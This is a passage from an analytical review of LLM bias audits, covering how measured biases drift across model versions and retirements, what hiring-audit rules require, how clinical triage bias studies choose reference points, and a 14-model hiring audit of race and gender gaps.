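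| Comparison | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British and US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The elite premium fell from €16,950 to €12,966. Nearly all of the fall came from the American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while the premiums for Oxford and Tsinghua barely moved.

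A joint test of all nine effects indicates that the pattern changed (p = 0.005). After correction for multiple tests, there is significant evidence that GPT-4.1 treated these particular founders differently a year later on four of the effects: elite education, French names, Chinese universities, and British universities. There is no significant evidence that any of these changes would appear with other names of the same kind. The first finding is closer to what an organization needs to know when it checks whether its old audit result still holds.

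But the four significant results depend on the assumption that GPT-4.1 doesn't vary from one day to the next for unrelated reasons. Its two runs in the fall of 2026 were very similar, which supports this assumption. Other models were less steady. The elite premium of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks, and within its September run it rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini repeated each run only once, which isn't enough to estimate how much variation is normal.

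Some of the old audit's findings also remained usable. Equivalence tests ruled out a change of 0.20 or more for five of the nine effects, including the elite premium and the advantage for women. A fund could still have relied on the 2025 result to tell whether GPT-4.1 favored elite founders, but not to tell how it treated French founders.

Facchini can't say what caused the changes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model, but nothing links such a change to these results. The 2025 records also lack the model name that OpenAI's server returned with each answer, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested it.

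### Whether bias persists in a class of models

Facchini argues more broadly that a whole class of models shares the same bias because developers train them on similar data, so the bias persists when a provider replaces one model with another. Facchini also argues that audit evidence expires when the model is replaced, because it applies only to the model that was audited. To test these claims, Facchini compared each model from the 2025 audit with its successor.

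| Provider | Older model and successor | Elite premium ($d$) | Elite premium (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral | Large 2411, Large 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

For all four providers, the overall pattern of effects differed between the two models. Only the OpenAI models were run on the same day, so for the other three providers the differences may partly reflect changes the provider made during the year between runs. This makes the differences harder to explain, but a fund that switched to the successor model would have an outdated audit either way.

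It is harder to say which successors are more biased. Mistral's premium more than doubled when measured as $d$ but fell when measured in euros, because the new model's investments vary much less in size. OpenAI's premium nearly doubled in euros while $d$ fell slightly. Only DeepSeek's change in the elite premium remains significant after correction for all the comparisons, and its premium also changed form. The old model funded elite founders about 7 percentage points more often and gave the founders it funded €30,435 more if they were elite. With the new model, these gaps were about 33 points and €9,403. An auditor who tracked only the amounts given to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

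The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs of the original pitch, an AI tool for learning languages. In October 2026, Facchini also had six models judge five other startups, including a bookkeeping tool, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for used children's clothing. Across the 36 combinations of model and startup, the premium was positive in 35 and significant in 33, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the premium varied between startups, so Facchini's claim that the bias doesn't depend on the industry is true only of its direction. Within each of the five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest premium was 1.6 to 2.7 times the smallest. Some of that variation may come from the order of the runs, which was the same for every model.

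These results support the first half of the claim less strongly than they seem to. Facchini chose elite education partly because every model was likely to favor it, and formulated the hypothesis after seeing the data from 2025 and September 2026. The advantage for women is more informative because gender is a protected trait, and this advantage was also positive in all 16 runs, with $d$ between 0.07 and 0.54. But GPT-4.1's preference for French names vanished within a year, and the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues found a preference for White names only in its oldest model. Because some biases persist across models and others do not, an auditor can't know whether a bias has persisted without testing the new model.

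The second half has better support. The strongest evidence is that Facchini could no longer access three of the four models a year later.

### Score changes between downloadable models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how far scores move from one release to the next, using downloaded models, which a provider can't silently update. The study tested three generations each of the Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, safety and social bias. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points between one generation and the next, compared with 2.2 points from random variation alone in a simulation with no real change. Of the changes, 47.5% were declines.

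One of the benchmarks was a version of BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Models | First generation | Second generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 40.8 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen | 40.7 | 65.0 | 43.0 |
| Mistral | 49.7 | 56.2 | 61.3 |
| Gemma | 31.7 | 30.3 | 65.0 |

Qwen's third generation scored 22 points lower on BBQ than its second, so the older score was a poor guide to the newer one. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the model became more prejudiced, because a model can also lose points on BBQ by misunderstanding a question or the answer format. One of the three prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, but the researchers cut off every response after 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A newer model that reasoned at greater length could have lost points just because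 it was cut off before it answered.

The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and none of the benchmarks asked for decisions such as whom to hire or which patient to treat first. A hospital therefore can't use the 8-point average to estimate how quickly a triage audit goes out of date. The average does support the researchers' narrower conclusion that nobody should carry a score over to a new release without testing that release.

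### Opposite results from one GPT-4o snapshot

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger change under the same model name. In the experiment, an AI agent tried 11 ways of answering questions, such as reasoning step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the agent gave more weight to the methods that won. Liu measured how much training on one kind of task changed the weights the agent later learned on another. A score of zero means no carryover, and Liu calls an average above 0.5 strong.

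In May 2026, eight runs of GPT-4o's August 6, 2024 snapshot had an average score of 1.18. In June, eight runs of the same snapshot all scored exactly zero. Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was an unannounced update to the model.

A technical failure seems more likely. Each of GPT-4o's judgments should have raised or lowered the weight of some method. Liu reports that even a judge that picks winners at random leaves the weights clearly uneven, so a changed GPT-4o should not have produced a perfect zero eight times. One would expect exact zeros if no usable judgments had reached the agent, for example because requests failed or the program could not read the replies. On June 27, Liu ran the test again with the same snapshot through a different service, and the carryover returned, at 0.99 in one direction and 1.17 in the other. If an update to the snapshot had caused the zeros,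 OpenAI would have had to undo it within weeks.

Another possibility is that a different model answered. In both May and June, Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, a company that passes requests on to the provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 research papers, and tested three of them. Zhang and colleagues compared patterns in the answers from 24 of the models on offer with those of known models, and 11 failed the check. On questions from medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues masked the resellers' names, so it is unclear whether Liu's was among them.

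Liu's case is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI changed a dated snapshot. Saving the raw replies would have exposed a technical failure, and sending some of the same requests directly to OpenAI would have helped detect a substituted model.

### When the reference model disappears

A model's retirement is easier to document than a silent update. Facchini compared the notice companies promise before retiring a model with what happened to the models in the study. DeepSeek's models ran on the servers of another company, Together AI.

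| Company | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on January 14, 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice for Large 2411 |
| Google | None for stable models | 3.5 months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Withdrew DeepSeek V3.1 from its standard service in May 2026 |

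OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts Facchini examined guarantees that a particular model will stay available or unchanged.

After a model is retired, researchers can still give a new model the old cases and compare its answers with the ones they saved. But they can't rerun the old model to measure random variation or find out how it would have responded to a new label or different wording. If OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o snapshot used in the 2024 emergency study, for example, nobody could add a label to that benchmark and compare how GPT-4o and its successors respond to it. Researchers can reduce this problem by running the old and new models on the same day before the old one shuts down, as Facchini did with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also need to save every answer. Fan and colleagues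 kept only the totals, so they can't check which answers changed between two generations.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's open weights, the numbers it learned in training, can keep running the same model. Eight of the nine models in the 2024 emergency study had open weights, so other researchers can still repeat those results. DeepSeek V3.1 also remained available after Together AI withdrew it, because DeepSeek had published the weights, although few organizations have the hardware to run so large a model. Facchini's theory doesn't apply to organizations that host a model themselves, since they decide when it changes.

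Even with fixed weights, a model's answers can change with the software, the standing instructions or the numerical precision. Fan and colleagues compressed their models to four bits per weight to save memory, so their scores may not match those of the uncompressed versions. An auditor has to record these settings along with the weights. An organization that rents an open model from a hosting company also depends on that company to keep the settings the same.

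### What current rules require

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring and promotion tools for bias. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. According to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer can rely on an audit for one year. The employer must publish the date of the audit and the date it began using the tool, but the required summary doesn't have to include the version of any underlying model.

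The model behind a hiring tool can change before an audit reaches the one-year limit. Suppose an employer had audited a tool based on Gemini 3.7 Flash on September 14, 2026. On October 8, Google began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The employer could still use the audit for another 11 months while a different model screened the applicants. DCWP's guidance doesn't address whether replacing a tool's model makes it a different tool.

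The law also relies mainly on records of a tool's real decisions, and allows test cases only when there are too few records. Real decisions are better evidence of what happens to applicants. But if the provider replaced the model partway through the year, the records combine decisions from two models and may not accurately represent either one.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a new audit when a model changes. It requires high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to undergo a new conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". However, Facchini points out that the Act sets no notice period for changes to the model underlying such a system. The company that sells the tool may not know that the model has changed.

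Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have required organizations to assess high-risk systems every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The state repealed and replaced the act on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The replacement applies from January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan describes it as narrower in *A view from DC* (2026).

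### Proposals and their costs

Facchini proposes that every response identify the model version that produced it, and that organizations keep this record. This would cost very little and would expose a redirect such as Google's, but it would not expose every change. Between September and October 2026, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, while the model name returned with each answer stayed the same. Anthropic promises not to change its fixed versions, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. A complete record would have to include those too, and only the provider can supply it.

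Facchini also wants model changes, rather than a fixed schedule, to trigger new audits. Fan and colleagues recommend the same, and would count any change to the weights, the size, the post-training or the way the model processes text. Sending requests to a model is cheap, since Liu made about 26,000 for about $44, but independent auditors and expert reviewers cost far more. Audits in New York face another obstacle, because a newly changed model has no records of real decisions yet. An immediate audit would have to use test cases.

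To catch changes that a provider doesn't announce, an organization would have to keep testing the model, and small tests miss small changes. With 5,400 requests per run, Facchini's design could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 in the elite premium. The smallest change a test can reliably detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so a weekly check with 540 requests could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.10 × √10 ≈ 0.32, three times the fall in GPT-4.1's premium. Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Testing nine effects every week at the 5% level would produce about 23 a year even if the model never changed.

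Notice periods in contracts would give organizations time to test a new model before switching to it. Providers would then have to keep older models running longer, and would presumably charge for it.

Facchini's remaining proposal is to audit many models as a class, so that the evidence stays useful after any one of them is replaced. Such an audit gives better evidence of a bias's direction than of its size. In Facchini's data, the elite premium ranged from about zero to at least 0.88, depending on the model and the startup. A regulator could use the audit to decide which biases to look for in new models, but it would not show that an employer's current screening model treats applicants equally.

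## When a difference between groups is an error

An employer has no good reason to treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their race, but a doctor may have a good reason to treat two patients differently because of a trait such as age. When someone over 50 develops migraines, doctors usually order a brain scan to rule out other causes. Most younger people with typical migraines don't need one.

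*Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on simulated headache patients. GPT-5.2 recommended an MRI scan for 57.1% of migraine patients over 50, although there were few of them, and for 20.0% of younger ones. Older migraine patients should be scanned more often, so equal rates would have been worse. The smaller GPT-5-mini recommended codeine to 19.0% of patients over 70 and 13.1% of those under 30, a difference that could be due to chance. Codeine is riskier for older people, so the model erred by not being more cautious with them.

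### Four reference points

Researchers need some idea of the right answer before they can call a difference an error. They use four reference points: equal treatment within a counterfactual pair, the model's own control case, a physician's judgment, and a recorded outcome or clinical guideline.

All four can disagree about the same answers. Suppose a set of emergency notes describes minor injuries, such as back pain from lifting a box, and none mentions a psychiatric symptom. Suppose also that 30% of unhoused patients and 10% of housed patients with such injuries have undetected depression. A model recommends a mental health assessment for 30% of the patients labeled "unhoused", 10% of those labeled "housed" and 12% of the control cases. (All of these numbers are invented.)

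| Reference point | Right rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment within a pair | The same for both groups | A gap of 20 points |
| The model's control case | 12% for both | 18 points too high for unhoused patients, 2 too low for housed ones |
| Physicians who see no psychiatric symptom | 0% for both | 30 and 10 points too high |
| Recorded rates of depression | 30% and 10% | No error |

The last row makes the model look better than it is. The notes contain nothing about mood, so the model can't identify which patients are depressed. Among 100 unhoused patients, it would recommend an assessment for 30, of whom only about nine would have depression, and it would miss the other 21 depressed patients.

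A stricter use of outcomes checks the patients whom the model selected. Suppose the notes are more informative and the model does better:

| | Unhoused | Housed |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients with depression | 30 | 10 |
| Assessments for patients with depression | 24 | 8 |
| Assessments for patients without depression | 24 | 8 |

In both groups, the model finds 80% of the depressed patients, and half of the patients it recommends for assessment have depression. But it recommends an unnecessary assessment for 24 of the 70 unhoused patients without depression (34%) and for only 8 of the 90 housed ones (9%). *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, cites Chouldechova's proof that such conflicts between measures are unavoidable when the underlying rates differ, except in special cases such as perfect prediction. A researcher who judges a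 model by outcomes therefore has to decide which error rate should be equal across groups.

### The case that some variation is warranted

Doctors decide whether to screen a patient by weighing the chance of finding something against the cost of looking. If $p$ is the chance that the patient has the condition, $b$ the benefit of finding it and $c$ the cost of the assessment, then an assessment is worthwhile when

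$$p \times b > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{b}$$

Suppose the threshold $c/b$ is 20%. In the example of minor injuries, a doctor who followed this rule would assess every unhoused patient and no housed patient. Back pain from lifting a box provides almost no evidence about depression, so the patient's housing status is the best evidence in the note. A doctor who ignored it for the sake of equal treatment would miss depression in 30 of every 100 unhoused patients. For people who rarely see a doctor, the emergency visit may be the only chance to find it.

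The size of a gap in decisions can't show on its own whether a model is stereotyping, because a threshold can turn a modest difference in risk into a huge difference in decisions. In the example, a 20-point difference in risk produces a 100-point gap in recommendations. Omar and colleagues argue that the size of the differences they found raises concerns about stereotyping, though they concede that higher rates of depression among LGBTQIA+ and unhoused people may partly explain their results.

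### The case that a label alone is never enough

The opposing argument is that a label is not a symptom and that better evidence is easy to get. A nurse can ask every patient a few questions about mood and refer those whose answers suggest depression. This would also find depressed patients who are housed, all of whom the threshold rule misses. The two physicians who reviewed the emergency benchmark's back pain case saw no reason for an assessment.

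Unnecessary mental health assessments can also harm members of the group who are mentally well. Omar and colleagues warn that doctors may wrongly attribute a physical illness to a psychological cause or overlook other medical needs. Patients who realize that their identity prompted the assessment may lose trust in their doctors.

The models' answers also don't follow risk closely. In the back pain case, at least five of the nine models switched to recommending an assessment when the patient was labeled gay or lesbian, bisexual, non-binary, transgender or heterosexual. Most people are heterosexual, so a heterosexual patient's risk must be close to that of a patient whose orientation is unknown. "Unhoused" is not among these labels, although unhoused people have higher rates of depression. If the models were applying a threshold to risk, "unhoused" should have changed their answers and "heterosexual"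 should not have.

Anorexia is another example. Doctors diagnose it far more often in women than in men, but when McCalla and colleagues gave models identical descriptions of men and women, the odds of that diagnosis were less than half as high for women (odds ratio 0.43). This reversal may result from the models avoiding a stereotype.

A label can therefore justify a different decision in principle, but it doesn't seem to justify the models' recommendations in the back pain case. Defending them would require evidence that they rise and fall with measured risk across many groups.

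Other gaps are harder to defend. For example, models recommended advanced tests less often for low-income patients, but it is difficult to think of a medical reason why a CT scan would be less useful to a poorer patient with the same symptoms.

### Why the control case is not neutral

A control case leaves out the patient's race and gender, but the model may still assume them. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) asked o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to write 36,000 descriptions of US patients with 18 medical conditions. They let the models choose each patient's race and gender, then compared the results with published statistics.

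For the median condition, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's descriptions and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. The share of women was too low, by 27 and 23 points respectively. These errors varied widely between conditions, so neither model has a single default patient. Both models consistently overstated the share of whichever gender is more common among people with a condition.

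Such assumptions could distort any score that uses the control case. Suppose a model recommends a treatment to 60% of patients labeled "White" and 50% of those labeled "Black", a gap of 10 points regardless of what the model assumes about unlabeled patients. If it assumes an unlabeled patient is Black, the control rate will also be about 50%, so the label "White" will appear to add 10 points and "Black" will appear to change nothing. If it assumes the patient is White, "Black" will appear to remove 10 points and "White" will appear to change nothing.

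Docking and colleagues studied how models write about patients, but a model may make different assumptions when it reads an unlabeled note. Comparing two labeled groups avoids the problem whether or not the assumptions differ.

### Real emergency records with the gender changed

Young and Matthews made such a comparison using records of real visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each of the 9,368 cases included the patient's real age, gender, complaint, vital signs and medications. The records were anonymous, so they added invented first names. Five models rated each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

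The researchers made a second version of 9,346 of the cases, changing only the gender and the first name. They did not do this for the other 22, which involved complaints such as prostate problems, because changing the gender would have made no medical sense. Even a strict test of equal treatment therefore has to account for the fact that gender sometimes matters.

The table shows how often the two versions of a case received different ratings. Under another set of instructions, the researchers removed the name, age and gender, which made the two versions identical. The last two columns are calculated from the ratios they report.

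| Model | Different ratings, gender changed | Different ratings, identical text | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 5.2% | 4.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 6.1% | 6.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 21.0% | 22.8% |

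Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute any rate below 5% to random variation. All five models exceeded 5%, so the researchers concluded that all five respond to gender. The second column of percentages undermines this conclusion for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, whose ratings differed about as often, or more often, when the texts were identical. Removing a patient's age may make a model less certain, so this column measures noise imperfectly. Still, a discordant pair from one of these three models is poor evidence that gender caused the difference.

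The direction of the changes is better evidence, because noise should affect women and men equally. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. When the two texts were identical, the ratio was 1.00. Its net disadvantage for women was about 4.4 percentage points. In chest pain cases, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. The chest pain result is especially worrying because doctors have often evaluated women with heart attacks more slowly than men and treated them less aggressively.

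Young and Matthews also tested two models on versions that changed only the gender or only the name. With DeepSeek, changing the gender alone produced a ratio of 1.57, and replacing the name with another of the same gender had almost no directional effect. With Gemini, changing the gender alone had no directional effect. They concluded that the same bias had opposite causes in the two models. But they ran this part of the Gemini test through a different service from the main test, and every variant differed from the original in 18% to 19% of cases. The change of service may have caused some of those differences, so the DeepSeek result is more reliable.

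DeepSeek appears fair when judged by outcomes. Among patients it rated as level 3, the hospital had admitted 43% of both women and men, and the largest difference at any level was 1.3 percentage points. This measure, called calibration, shows whether a rating means the same thing for women as for men, but not whether a patient would have received the same rating if their gender were different.

The calibration result may also be less informative than it seems. The researchers say they linked every vignette to the outcome of the original visit. If they included the versions with the patient's gender changed, the groups of women and men consisted mostly of the same visits, so their admission rates could have differed very little. Admission is also a doctor's decision, so it can reflect the same biases as triage.

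The nurses' original ratings may also be biased, and a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce any such bias. Gemini matched them most often, in 44.3% of cases.

A model can also treat groups equally while making poor decisions. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step, the ratio of women to men rated less urgent fell from 1.34 to 1.00, but Gemini put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Triage is useless if nearly everyone comes first, and Gemini's agreement with the nurses was close to chance.

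### Physicians and guidelines as the reference

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the launch on 60 vignettes written by clinicians. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care, and they agreed closely.

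The researchers used a factorial design, presenting each vignette in 16 versions that covered every combination of two races, two sexes, the presence or absence of a misleading comment from a friend or relative, and the presence or absence of a barrier to care such as limited insurance. The reference patient was a White man with no misleading comment and no barrier, so the design did not need an unlabeled control case.

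ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses about clear emergencies. It made this kind of error for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe the service as resistant to the biases found in other models. They also acknowledge that the data are compatible with an error rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for White patients. The study therefore can't show that ChatGPT Health treats the two groups equally.

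The percentages correspond to 19 and 16 errors among 112 responses for each race. The whole difference comes from one vignette, which described a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and included his laboratory results. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in four of eight responses when he was Black and one of eight when he was White. With so few responses, chance could easily produce that split. Nearly all of the other errors came from two versions of an asthma case. In the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a reviewer objected that 960 responses aren't 960 separate tests if most of the variations leave the answer unchanged.

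Half of the vignettes had two acceptable answers, because the physicians considered two neighboring levels of urgency reasonable. In these cases, comparing a model's answers with the physicians' can miss unequal treatment. If a model always gave White patients the more urgent level and Black patients the less urgent one, every answer would be acceptable but the treatment would still be unequal. To check for this, Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether race or sex shifted the recommendation in these cases, and they found no significant effect.

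The difference is larger among the simulated headache patients, but the evidence about its cause is weaker. Auger and Scott counted advice as unsafe if it told a patient with a dangerous condition, such as meningitis or bleeding around the brain, to wait for a routine appointment or manage the problem at home. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe advice to 23.5% of the women with such conditions and 7.3% of the men. These percentages and their confidence intervals are consistent with counts of 19 of 81 women and 4 of 55 men. The paper reports an odds ratio of 3.2, but that is the ratio of the two percentages. The odds ratio would be about 3.9.

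Unlike the cases in EQUITRIAGE, these women and men were different simulated patients with different symptoms, and the researchers had deliberately left some histories incomplete. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe advice was 7.0% with complete histories and 42.9% when four-fifths of the information was missing. If the women happened to have less complete histories or conditions that are harder to recognize, a gap could appear even if the model ignored sex. Every unsafe answer was clearly an error, because the patient had an emergency. The researchers could test whether sex caused the difference by changing the patient's sex in the same transcripts and running them again.

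### Do the clinical tests agree?

Tests that measure the same bias should at least agree on its direction, and the gastroenterology study and the emergency benchmark do. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, the odds of a mental health referral were 1.50 times the control patient's for Black transgender women and 1.63 times for Black unhoused patients. The odds were also higher for low-income and unemployed patients. An odds ratio of 1.50 would raise a referral rate of 20% to about 27%.

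The dizziness study by Tessler and colleagues found the opposite. The emergency figures in the table come from the version of the benchmark used to test OpenEvidence.

| Mental health recommendation, compared with control | Black transgender women | Unhoused patients |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency benchmark | 47%, compared with 9% | 78–87%, compared with 9% |
| Gastroenterology | Odds 1.50 times as high | Odds 1.63 times as high (Black patients) |
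| Dizziness | 12.2 points lower | 7.7 points lower |

Chance can't explain the reversal, and neither can different research traditions, since the teams overlapped and used similar labels.

Results for low-income patients also went in opposite directions. The models recommended advanced testing for them less often in the emergency study, but recommended brain imaging for them 4.0 percentage points more often in the dizziness study.

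The control rate may be part of the explanation. It was 9% in the emergency test, so the rate there could not have fallen by 12.2 points, as it did in the dizziness test. But this does not explain why labels that raised the rate in one test lowered it in the other.

The complaint may also affect the results. Anxiety can cause dizziness, so a model may consider a referral for many control patients but look for a physical cause when a label suggests poor access to care. Researchers could separate the effect of the complaint from that of the question's wording by giving the same models both sets of cases with both questions.

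Without physicians' answers, it is also unclear which result is worse for patients. The models in the emergency study may be recommending unnecessary assessments for unhoused patients, and the models in the dizziness study may be withholding referrals that these patients need.

The reversal makes it hard to treat either test as a measure of a general tendency to send marginalized patients to mental health care. Both tests could still reflect something weaker, such as a general sensitivity to labels, with the direction of the effect depending on the case. If so, models with the largest gaps in one test should tend to have the largest gaps in the other, whatever the direction. Researchers would have to compare results model by model to check this, because averages over a group of models can't show it.

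Other studies give reasons to doubt even this weaker idea. In EQUITRIAGE, Nemotron changed its ratings most often but favored neither gender by much, while DeepSeek changed them far less often and had the clearest bias against women. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested models on dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted slightly better outcomes for women than for men, and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted slightly worse ones. Both differences were less than a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale, so they matter little to patients, but they were in opposite directions.

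The dizziness and eating disorder studies both found larger differences between groups when the diagnosis was unclear. Tessler and colleagues found that the gaps in referrals shrank when vignettes included clearer diagnostic information. Physicians are also most likely to accept more than one answer in unclear cases, so their judgment is least useful as a reference where the models' answers vary most. For these cases, researchers need counterfactual pairs to detect unequal treatment, and they need patient outcomes to judge which treatment was better.

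## Whether newer models have changed in a consistent direction

The clinical tests' results differ on the direction of a bias even among models of about the same age, so they can't show whether that direction has changed over the years. Researchers would need to give one test to many models of different ages. In the largest comparison of this kind, which concerns hiring, Gao and colleagues put the same prompt to 14 models released between 2023 and 2026, and only the oldest significantly favored White names.

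### Fourteen models and one hiring prompt

The researchers started with 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, sampled to match the mix of large firms that Kline and colleagues had tested. For each advertisement they built four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers showed each model one applicant at a time, along with the advertisement's firm, job title, location and date but not its full text, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that each model would give its most likely answer. After they dropped a few incomplete records, 24,024 pairs remained for each model.

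Only discordant pairs affect the gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes to only the White applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443, and it treated the two alike in all the others. With $b$ and $c$ for these two counts and $N$ for the number of pairs,

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{N} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 2.12 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is almost exactly the gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among large American employers.

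The gender comparison uses pairs of men and women with names from the same racial group, with 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. In the table, a positive gap favors White names over Black names, or men over women. An asterisk marks a gap that remains significant after correction for the number of models.

| Model | Release | "Yes" rate, race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
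| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar. 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov. 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug. 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug. 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct. 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
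| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov. 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb. 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Mar. 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar. 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr. 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |

(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it a year later.)

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across model generations, in which OpenAI's models favored White names in 2023, favored Black names in 2024, and were neutral in 2026. They suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment, then brought them back as the methods improved.

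The results after 2023 show no such return for race. The average advantage for Black names was 1.0 points among the models from 2024, 0.5 among those from 2025 and 0.9 among those from 2026. The average advantage for women shrank from 2.3 points in 2024 to 0.8 in 2025 and 0.3 in 2026. Without Claude 3 Haiku, the 2024 average for women would be 1.1 points, still higher than in the later years. These averages are rough because each year has only four or five models, from different developers.

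The paper also reports that models favoring White names tend to favor men, and treats this as a sign that one mechanism shifted both the race and gender gaps. But the pattern depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models and −0.07 without that model.

### Other explanations for the reversal

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model from 2023 in the audit, so a trait specific to that model could be mistaken for one shared by its generation. Other models from that time differed in which groups they favored. GPT-4 disfavored African American names in the study by Lippens, while Claude 2.0 favored women and Black people when prompts labeled demographics explicitly. Perhaps models differed more between developers in 2023 than they did between years.

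The age of the tested version of GPT-3.5 Turbo is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues give no snapshot names, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-3.5 changed between March and June 2023. The version used in the hiring audit may have been newer than May 2023.

Differences in model size also make it hard to compare versions. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came out four months apart, and their race gaps differ by 2.85 points, which is more than the 2.73 points between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Because the Llama models differ in both size and version, the comparison can't separate the effects of each. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Haiku 4.5 are easier to compare because both belong to Anthropic's line of small models. The advantage for women fell from 5.80 points in the older model to 0.41 in the newer one, but the advantage for Black names went from 0.35 to 0.70, a change small enough to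 be chance.

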